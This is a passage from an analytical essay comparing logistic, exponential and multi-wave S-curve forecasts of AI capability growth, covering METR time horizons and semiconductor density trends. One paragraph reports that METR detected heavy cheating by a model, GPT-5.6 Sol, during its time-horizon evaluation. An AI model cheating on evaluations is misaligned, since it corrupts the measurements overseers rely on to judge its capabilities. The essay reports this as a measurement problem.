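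The single logistic appears to fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. The paper doesn't give units, but these must be squared minutes, because the longest horizon in the data is about 173 minutes. The typical errors are therefore about 5 and 18 minutes.

But the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues concede, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The logistic was fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes, where almost only the latest models count. An error of 10% on the 173-minute model adds about 300 (17²) to the total squared error. GPT-2's horizon was a couple of seconds, and a fit that overestimated it a hundredfold would add about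 11. Scoring both curves in minutes therefore favours the logistic, because only the logistic was fitted to minimise that error. The logistic also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two.

Another of their results shows how much the fitting criterion matters. When they used exponentials instead of logistics in the two-part model, its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential. The simple exponential is a special case of the two-part model, with the reasoning term set to zero, so the two-part model could not have done worse if both had been fitted by the same criterion. The gap must come from fitting the two-part model to predict success on individual tasks instead of the horizons.

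METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign that growth in the horizon is slowing, and because, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes". The second problem, which is the one in the three-reading table, is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling or that the ceiling is far away.

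### What later models scored

With 15 data points, Ge and colleagues could not afford to hold any back for testing, and they wrote that later data should decide between the curves. METR has since published several more horizons:

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 |
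| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |

The single logistic failed within two weeks of the paper's publication. Claude Opus 4.5 was on METR's page seven weeks before the paper came out, but it wasn't among the paper's 15 models. Its best estimate is above the implied ceiling of three to four hours, though its interval is wide enough to include that ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an interval for Opus 4.6 whose lower end is above the ceiling, and the Mythos figures relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* are higher still.

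The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that, so testing it against the exponential requires later data. Both forecasts were far too low by February 2026. Doubling every seven months from a time horizon of about three hours in November 2025 gives four hours by February, but METR measured twelve.

In November METR extended its suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and warns that measurement is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results show no sign of the plateau, although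 five months after the predicted inflection point is early to look for one.

People who extrapolated exponentials also guessed too low. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of a working week, about 40 hours, is well above the first guess and well below the second.

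Ge and colleagues said they aimed only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML makes the same argument under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The later data support the modest claim better than the title, since nobody's curve, logistic or exponential, predicted the twelve-hour result in February.

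### How far to trust the horizons

The measurements that refuted the logistic also have serious limits, mainly a shortage of long tasks. The suite METR used from January to November 2026 had 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and that people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. METR relied on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

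For a model near the top of the suite, the horizon depends heavily on choices in the analysis. METR's Alexander Barry recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several reasonable ways:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the tasks METR kept private | 7 h 11 min |
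| Private tasks and corrected lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Extra successes can shorten the estimated horizon, which seems odd. When a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the standard curve can fit those failures only by falling less steeply. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. Turning those failures into successes steepens the curve and brings the crossing back to nine hours.

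Errors in the task lengths are large enough to matter. By Barry's estimate, 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in a noisy set are also more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. Corrections for these errors are very uncertain, but all of Barry's published figures for this model are too high to fit a ceiling of three to four hours. A cruder check requires no curve fitting. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

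Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. If METR counts those attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours, and if it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

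Equal steps on METR's chart may also not mean equal progress. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly with the logarithm of length elsewhere. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

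This matters when fitting growth curves because a steadily improving model would appear to leap through the flat region and then slow down. The effect seems small overall. Nguyen and Fithian plotted a measure of ability that doesn't convert back into human time, and it followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly. They don't challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep regions, in which case a plateau in the horizon might come from the tasks rather than the models.

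The long-run growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. Between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from a couple of seconds to twelve hours, which is about 14 doublings. If the twelve-hour figure is too high by a factor of two, there were still 13 doublings, and the average doubling time changes by less than a tenth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole analysis, and also found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

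A ceiling, however, shows up as a bend at the end of the series, where the measurements are worst, and not in the average growth rate. When METR switched task suites in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. In the old data, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three months later, was only 25% higher than GPT-5's. The latest points in the logistic fit were therefore uncertain by more than the growth between them, and a 5% error was enough to ruin the estimate in the three-reading example. The same switch cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Measurement error also makes it hard to tell whether growth in METR's data has recently accelerated. METR's Thomas Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much growth sped up in 2025.

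All of this concerns tasks that a program can score, and models do much worse on work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

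Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and between June and October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. Shorter horizons on messy work wouldn't by themselves imply a ceiling, since they could still double just as fast. The slower growth is more relevant, but it covers only four months at one company. If it continues, different kinds of work may have different ceilings, and a curve fitted to one kind would be of little use for estimating the ceilings of the others.

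### What to assume when the mechanism is unknown

When forecasters can't estimate a ceiling from the data, their best alternative is to understand what drives the growth. An epidemiologist can predict where an epidemic will level off from how easily the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. For trends that nobody understands this well, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

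He illustrates this with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt soon but not the first, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be a remarkable coincidence.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same argument in 1993, and it is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a trend has run for T years and that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to end within x more years, that fraction must already exceed T/(T + x), which has probability

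x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so in 2026 the trend's age, T, is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven more is 50%.

The formula is equivalent to assuming that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of trends that outlast t years is proportional to 1/t. Alexander says he doesn't know what this even means for AI. If the share falls as 1/t² instead, which means fewer very long-lived trends, the chance that this trend ends within two years rises to 40%. If it falls as 1/√t, the chance drops to 12%. If trends end at random at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay, then knowing how long this trend has lasted doesn't help predict how long it has left.

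The starting date matters just as much. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance that it ends within two more years to 18%. But someone who thinks the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024 has only a little over two years of history at the end of 2026, and should put that chance at nearly one half. The argument provides no way to choose between these dates because it doesn't consider what drives the trend.

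We also may not be looking at a random moment. People mostly argue about when a trend will end after it has become spectacular, and a trend is more spectacular near its peak than at its start. If this means we are looking at the trend late, the formula overestimates how much time is left.

The 22% is the chance that the trend changes shape, which could mean speeding up as well as levelling off. METR's time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run but about every four months recently. On that measure, the old trend has already ended; sceptics expected growth to slow, but it sped up.

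The default barely constrains the ceiling, even if we accept all its assumptions. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 in two years and about 4,000 in seven. The default implies a 22% chance that the remaining growth is less than a factor of 11 and a 50% chance that it is more than a factor of 4,000.

The default is most useful as a check on people who announce a plateau without giving a reason. Alexander offers it only for cases where nothing is known about the inputs, but something is known about Anthropic's spending on computing. At its present growth rate, that spending would exceed the world's annual economic output within six years, so a median forecast of seven more years at that rate can't be right, however long the trend has lasted.

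## How successive S-curves can add up to an exponential

Even if forecasters know where one technology will level off, they can't say when its field will, because engineers may switch to another technology with a higher ceiling. Computing power kept growing as computer makers moved from vacuum tubes to single transistors and then to integrated circuits. People who defend exponential trends often rely on this argument, which holds only under certain conditions that simple arithmetic can show.

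### Adding technologies together

Perrin Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel, at Rockefeller University in New York, developed a method for splitting a record of growth into overlapping logistic curves. They called the pieces loglets, from "logistic" and "wavelet". The model is a sum:

N(t) = Σ K_i / (1 + exp(−r_i(t − t_i)))

Technology i contributes one wave, with its own ceiling K_i, rate r_i and midpoint t_i. The analyst chooses the number of waves, and software adjusts the three numbers for each until the sum of the waves fits the data. To check a single wave, the analyst subtracts all the others from the data and sees whether the remainder follows Fisher and Pry's straight line.

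In a hypothetical example, four technologies have ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Successive midpoints are six years apart, and each technology takes six years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 50 | 12 | 1.5 | 74 |
| 12 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 122 | 731 |
| 18 | 10 | 100 | 988 | 5,000 | 6,098 |
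| 24 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,878 | 10,988 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,998 | 11,108 |

The first technology has almost stopped growing by year 6, but the total keeps rising roughly tenfold every six years until year 18, or about 47% a year (10^(1/6) = 1.47). If the series extended indefinitely into the past and future, the total would never differ from a steady exponential by more than 5%, and the separate waves would not be visible. Without a fifth technology, the total grows only 1.8-fold in the six years after year 18, and by 1% in the six years after that.

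If each ceiling is m times the last and the midpoints are Δ years apart, average growth is m^(1/Δ) − 1 a year. Growth stays exponential only if new curves keep arriving at the same interval and their ceilings keep rising by the same multiple. With tenfold increases in the ceiling, if the gaps stretch from 6 years to 12 and then 24, annual growth falls from 47% to 21% and then 10%. If the ceilings rise by a fixed amount instead (10, 20, 30, 40), the total grows only with the square of time. Each new curve must also start out growing faster than the overall trend, as in the table, where each starts at 108% a year. Otherwise its share of the total could never rise.

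A single logistic can also have a moving ceiling. *Carrying Capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) models the populations of several countries this way, with a ceiling that itself rises logistically. If the ceiling instead rises exponentially at a rate g, and g is below the quantity's own rate r, the quantity settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling and then grows at rate g. With the rates in the example above, it stays just below half of a ceiling that rises 47% a year. A forecaster could estimate today's ceiling correctly but treat it as fixed, and so underestimate the level in ten years by a factor of more than 20.

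In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) propose that a technology's ceiling rises when related technologies get ahead of it. They simulated ten technologies, each linked to about five others. Slow growth with strong spillovers lasted much longer and reached a higher level than fast growth with weak spillovers, because the fast-growing technologies hit their ceilings before the linked technologies had raised them. They chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not calibrate them to real industries, so the model can't predict when AI will plateau.

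### When components multiply

Technologies that replace each other add up, but technologies that improve each other multiply. Ge and colleagues assume that AI works the second way, since reasoning training is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. Their Theorem 3.1 describes what happens when k such components, equally spaced in time, each follow a logistic with a ceiling of 1:

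f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on f for three periods:

- Up to time 0, f grows like e^(kx), an ordinary exponential.
- Between time 0 and the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which grows ever more slowly in percentage terms.
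- After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

A component that follows the logistic curve σ has a proportional growth rate of 1 − σ, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the component saturates. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the product f grows at a rate roughly equal to the number of components that still have room to grow. For example, if there are four components and each grows 10% a year until it saturates, the product grows by 46% a year at first, then by 33%, 21% and 10% as they saturate one by one, and finally not at all.

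The plateau comes from the definition of f, because each factor is at most 1 and k is fixed in advance, so the product can't exceed 1. If a new component started to grow whenever an old one saturated, the number of growing components would stay constant, and so would the growth rate. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough is coming. They also note that a modeller could split base models and reasoning further, into data, architecture and training methods, so k depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the technology.

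Even the gradual slowdown depends on the theorem's questionable assumption that every component grows at full speed from the start, including those whose inflection points are far in the future. This would mean that reasoning training was improving language models exponentially long before anyone invented it. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to real data is more realistic, because reasoning enters as a factor of 1 plus a logistic term and so changes nothing until it arrives. If all the components had this form, and a new one arrived every six years and multiplied the total by ten, growth would average 47% a year until the last component saturated, with no long slowdown beforehand.

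A product of S-curves can sustain the same exponential as a sum. Each new technology in a sum has to reach ten times the level of the one before, whereas in a product it only has to multiply what is already there by ten, and the saturated components keep contributing their fixed factors. Effective compute is a product of this kind, so it could keep growing after spending levelled off.

### Do real technologies come in waves?

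Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the idea of successive S-curves in his 1986 book *Innovation*. He argued that established companies keep spending near the top of one curve while newcomers start at the bottom of the next. Foster plotted performance against research effort rather than time. This matters for forecasting because progress per year can also slow when money moves elsewhere.

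Clayton Christensen (1992) tested the idea on disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve, Part I*. He found that individual components improved along S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance out of an old component than others that had already given up on it. He suggested that stalled progress may be a result, rather than a cause, of forecasts that a technology is maturing. If so, the plateaus in such data partly reflect managers' beliefs.

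The usual drawing of one S-curve crossing above another also fits some innovations badly. *Part II* of the study looks at new drive architectures, such as smaller disks, where newcomers did have the advantage. These drives often had less capacity, the established measure, so a chart of capacity alone would have made them look like failures. They sold first to makers of new kinds of computer who cared more about size.

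Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing, found an even less regular pattern, in which performance typically stays flat for long periods and then jumps. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back ahead. A logistic curve fitted to gas discharge during the flat years would have shown a convincing but false ceiling.

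Researchers often fit growth data with several logistic waves. For example, *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found six waves in transistor density. But a sum of logistics is so flexible that a close fit doesn't prove that the waves exist. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) starts from an exact Gompertz curve, which describes a single smooth process with one ceiling, and reproduces it closely with three logistic waves. An analyst who saw only the fit might wrongly infer that three separate technologies produced the curve.

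### Three waves of AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the sum of logistics to AI. By "singularity" they mean the point at which AI surpasses people across the board and its further progress runs away. Their data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems in each year from 1950 to 2023, as published by Our World in Data, and they fitted three waves:

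| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

They concluded that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation. They therefore think a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a cross-check, they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on a preprint server, and its midpoint also fell in 2024.

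The three waves fit the counts almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.9996 against 0.945 for a single exponential. But cumulative counts never fall, so many smooth curves fit them well, and the three waves have at least nine adjustable parameters. One rival formula, the log-periodic power law, did nearly as well, with an R-squared of 0.9995 and an almost identical score on a test that penalises extra parameters. This formula comes from the study of financial bubbles and describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. Its percentage errors were larger, averaging 15% against 3% for the three waves, but it fits closely enough that the data provide little evidence against runaway growth.

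The ceiling of the third wave is particularly uncertain. On the fitted curve, the wave had reached only 42% of its ceiling in 2023, when the data end. Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb requires at least half, and it assumes a single logistic. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve for the total, but their ceilings add up to about 1,250, compared with 1,740 for the total. The separate fits therefore leave room for about 490 more systems, and the fit to the total leaves room for about 970.

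More fundamentally, these counts don't measure capability. Each notable system counts as one, whether it plays checkers or writes most of a company's code. If developers put their money into fewer, larger models, the count of systems could flatten while capability rose quickly. That count may also be too low for recent years, because systems often become well known only after researchers have cited them for some time. Paper counts reflect how many people work on a subject and how much they publish. They are a useful sign of attention, but they can't really confirm the result for systems, because both counts rise when more researchers move into AI.

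Time horizons measure capability more directly than the number of systems does, and they have grown faster since 2024 than before. This undermines conclusions about superhuman AI drawn from a peak in the number of systems, though it doesn't refute a forecast about the number itself.

Even if the counts did track capability, the fitted curve suggests that past waves would be a poor guide to the next one. In 1993, at the midpoint of the second wave, the third wave was practically invisible, accounting for about one system out of 48. A forecaster using the same method then would have found two waves and put the ceiling near 79 systems. Thirty years later there were almost ten times that many. The example with ceilings of 10, 100 and so on makes the next technology much easier to detect, because it already accounts for about a sixth of the total when the current one reaches its midpoint.

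The earlier waves also don't follow a regular pattern, and two intervals and two ratios give forecasters very little data to extrapolate from. The successive midpoints are 36 and 31 years apart, and the ceilings rose by a factor of 4 and then 26.

Jin and colleagues point out that each wave of AI starts before the last has ended, and they expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out. The plateau they forecast therefore assumes no fourth wave, and their curve fit gives no evidence about whether one will come. Their case against an early singularity depends on their separate judgment that language models are extensions of deep learning and that going beyond them will require new theory.

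### Modis and the curve above the curves

Theodore Modis, the physicist who worked with Debecker on the errors of logistic fits, has argued for more than twenty years that a series of S-curves has an overall limit, even if new curves keep replacing old ones. Modis (2012) wrote *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* in response to Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts runaway technological change by about 2045. Kurzweil had already answered the objection that exponentials end. According to Modis, Kurzweil argued that small S-curves saturate but others replace them, and that the overall trend will flatten only after the singularity, too late to matter.

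Modis answers that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve, an envelope, which also saturates. His historical examples include the Italian railways, which spread in three waves that together trace a logistic curve. This is a good reason to doubt that a series of technologies can go on forever. But Kurzweil's reply was about where the limit lies, and that question remains for the envelope. Forecasters have to estimate its ceiling from far fewer data points, because each point is a whole technology.

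Modis offers two ways to find the ceiling. The first uses the moment when an exponential trend begins to affect society seriously, which Kurzweil called its "knee". Modis argues that a process can't have much impact below about a tenth of its final size. Looking at oil production, transistor counts and population, he places the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a 14-fold increase. Training compute fits this rule poorly. If its knee came with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then at 5× a year it would have grown 14-fold in about 20 months, so growth should have stopped by the summer of 2024. The rule ties impact to the fraction of the ceiling reached, but a technology's effect on society depends on its absolute performance, and it can be very disruptive at a millionth of its physical limit.

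His second method uses the lifetimes of successive technologies, which he says lengthen until the middle of the envelope and then shorten. He tried it on Microsoft Windows, measuring each version's lifetime as the time until the next release. Windows XP had lasted longest, and the next two versions had lasted only a little over half as long, so he judged Windows to be 69 to 80% exhausted and expected it to be fully exhausted by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted six years, longer than XP, so by his own measure XP had not marked the middle of the envelope.

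Modis's best-known evidence is a list of milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumes that all of them are equally important, and that importance is the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change from milestone i is therefore

ΔC_i = I / ΔT_i

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT_i is the gap that follows it. As the gaps shrink, change per milestone rises, and Modis fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic to the result. In an update after twenty years, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the exponential had called for new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared, while the logistic expected the next one around 2033.

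In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. He still concludes, from a shorter list of milestones that begins with the use of fire, that complexity is probably peaking about now, and he expects the next milestone around 2050. But the dates on that list don't show a slowdown, since the last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and then 28 years.

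Other curves also fit such lists of milestones. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the Kurzweil–Modis series with a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Modis also raises the possibility that there has been no acceleration, and that people list more recent events because they remember them better. If so, the milestones support neither a singularity nor a peak.

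The claimed peak also depends on when the next milestone after AI arrives, because nobody can use Modis's formula to calculate how much change AI brings until then. If the milestone arrives in 2050, as his curve predicts, AI will have brought roughly as much change as the Internet. If it arrives in 2030, the formula will give AI four times as much, and the curve will still be climbing.

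## Semiconductors: which measures have flattened and which have not

People who believe in successive S-curves usually cite computer chips, where exponential growth has outlived several technologies, but those who expect growth to end can also find a chip measure that supports them. Clock speed levelled off twenty years ago. Transistor size and the energy needed per operation are still falling, but more slowly than before. The amount of arithmetic an AI chip does per second, and per dollar, is still growing exponentially.

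Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, and none of these measures directly. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. For decades the other measures improved along with the transistor count, and people came to call all of these improvements Moore's law.

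### Why clock speeds stopped

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's clock speeds grew about 30% a year from 1971, when its first microprocessor ran at 0.74 MHz, to 2004, when its Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 MHz. Growth has since averaged about 2.5% a year, with Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reaching 6,200 MHz in short bursts. AI chips run at lower clock speeds than desktop chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 1,830 MHz for the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022, a speed that desktop processors passed in 2001.

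The obstacle was heat. A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches, and this energy is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls too, so each switch uses much less energy. The smaller transistor can switch more often, but its power still falls in proportion to its area, so the power used per square millimetre stays the same. While this "Dennard scaling" lasted, each generation of chips was denser and faster than the last without running hotter.

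The first column below shows one such generation, in which lengths shrink by 29% and density doubles. The other two show what happens when the voltage can't fall.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stuck, clock speeds up | Voltage stuck, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.35 | ×0.71 | ×0.71 |
| Clock speed | ×1.41 | ×1.41 | ×1 |
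| Power per mm² | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.41 |

By the mid-2000s, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further because transistors leak current even when they are off. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold multiplies an ideal transistor's leakage by ten. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power in chips whose smallest features were 1 micrometre wide to roughly 10% at 0.1 micrometres. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, later cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. One analysis cited by Ho and colleagues puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would allow a one-time halving of the energy per switch.

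Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to do more operations at the same time. Many programs gain little from this because each step depends on the one before. AI gains much more because most of its work is multiplying large matrices, and a chip can calculate many entries of the result at once. Someone who measured computing by clock speed in 2004 would have been right that clock speed was levelling off, but wrong to conclude that computing power for AI would level off too.

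### Two pulses or six

A chip can gain transistors because they get smaller or because the chip gets bigger. To separate the two, Burg and Ausubel took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made in each year from 1959 to 2013 and divided its transistor count by its area. Intel stopped publishing these figures in 2014. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months from the early 1970s, close to Moore's estimates. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months and then every 33. Chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years, explains the difference and accounts for about a quarter of the later growth in transistor counts.

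They then compared how well two models fit the density data, an exponential whose growth rate changes in 1973 and a sum of two logistic pulses. The pulses have midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and each takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The pulses scored −40 and the exponential −26 on the AICc, which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

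If each year's error were independent, a gap of 14 points would mean that the data support the pulses about 1,100 times (e^7) as strongly as the exponential. The errors weren't independent, because Burg and Ausubel found that every chip since 1999 was well above the exponential. A long run of similar errors contains less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true odds are lower, though the exponential clearly missed a pattern in the data.

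Burg and Ausubel's curves are logistic in density itself, not in its logarithm, although the table of results leaves this unclear by listing each ceiling as a power of ten. They took logarithms only when comparing the curve with the data, so that a 10% error would count equally in 1965 and 2005. Intel's first Core i7, from 2008, confirms this. It had 731 million transistors on 263 mm², or 2.8 million per mm². Two pulses in density give about 5 million per mm² for that year, while two pulses in the logarithm would give about 0.2 million.

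Forecasts depend on whether density or its logarithm follows a logistic curve. If the logarithm does, growth slows gradually over many orders of magnitude, whereas if density itself does, nearly all the slowing happens within the last factor of ten before the ceiling.

Some printed ceilings also can't be right. The first pulse has a ceiling of 10^3.0 transistors per mm², but its confidence interval runs from 10^3.45 to 10^3.50. The interval is probably correct, because a finer version of the model has a ceiling of 10^3.45 at about the same date. The first ceiling should therefore be about 3,000 instead of 1,000. The second ceiling, 10^7.0 or 10 million, lies within its interval.

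The finer version has six waves, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, and an AICc of −46. In a typical wave, density grows at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changes for three or more. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to inventions, from the planar transistor of 1959 to deep-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer circuits, in the 1990s. Two of these six ceilings also fall outside their intervals. The fifth, 10^5.83, is just above its upper limit of 10^5.8. The sixth is given as 10^9.95, with an interval from 10^6.9 to 10^7.0, and is almost certainly a misprint for 10^6.95, which is a thousand times lower.

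Burg and Ausubel also drew an S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves, a step they called a speculative leap. On this curve, density levels off "after one or possibly two more pulses". In 2021, they thought the next pulse was due.

### The ceiling after 2013

Intel passed the second ceiling in 2014, a year after the data end. Its Core M processor had 1.3 billion transistors on 82 mm², or 16 million per mm². Burg and Ausubel wrote that unofficial figures for newer chips seemed to support their model, but that is hard to reconcile with the Core M's density.

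AI chips have advanced much further. The table uses NVIDIA's figures, as listed by Wccftech, for chips up to the B200. The transistor count for the newest chip comes from SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GK110 | 2012 | 7.1 | 551 | 13 |
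| GP100 (P100) | 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 25 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | up to 1,716 | at least 121 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | up to 1,716 | at least 196 |

The last two areas are upper limits. Each of these chips has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) as large as the printing equipment allows, according to Glenn K. Lockwood. A magazine article on Readly (2024) gives the maximum as about 858 mm² per die. If all the transistors are on those two dies, dividing the transistor count by twice that area gives a minimum density.

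Rubin therefore has about 20 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the second ceiling allows. Graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI runs on, are denser than Intel's processors, which explains part of the gap. In 2012 the GK110 had more than 10 million transistors per square millimetre, while Intel's best chips had just under 10 million. But this difference accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, and the Core M shows that Intel's own chips also exceeded the ceiling.

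So 10 million was wrong as a fixed limit. Burg and Ausubel could reply that this growth is the further pulse they expected. The size of the growth is consistent with that, since the ceilings of their successive waves rose by factors of 8 to 22. But they gave no date or height for the next pulse, and two more pulses of that size could accommodate growth of several hundredfold, so Rubin's density is a weak test of their forecast.

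Comparing the second pulse with a plain exponential is a better test. An exponential that starts from the GK110 in 2012 and doubles every 33 months gives 160 million for the H100, which is too high by a factor of 1.6, and about 440 million for Rubin, which is too high by a factor of at most 2.2. The second pulse's ceiling was too low by factors of 10 and 20, so the pulse forecast much worse than the exponential even though it fitted the past better.

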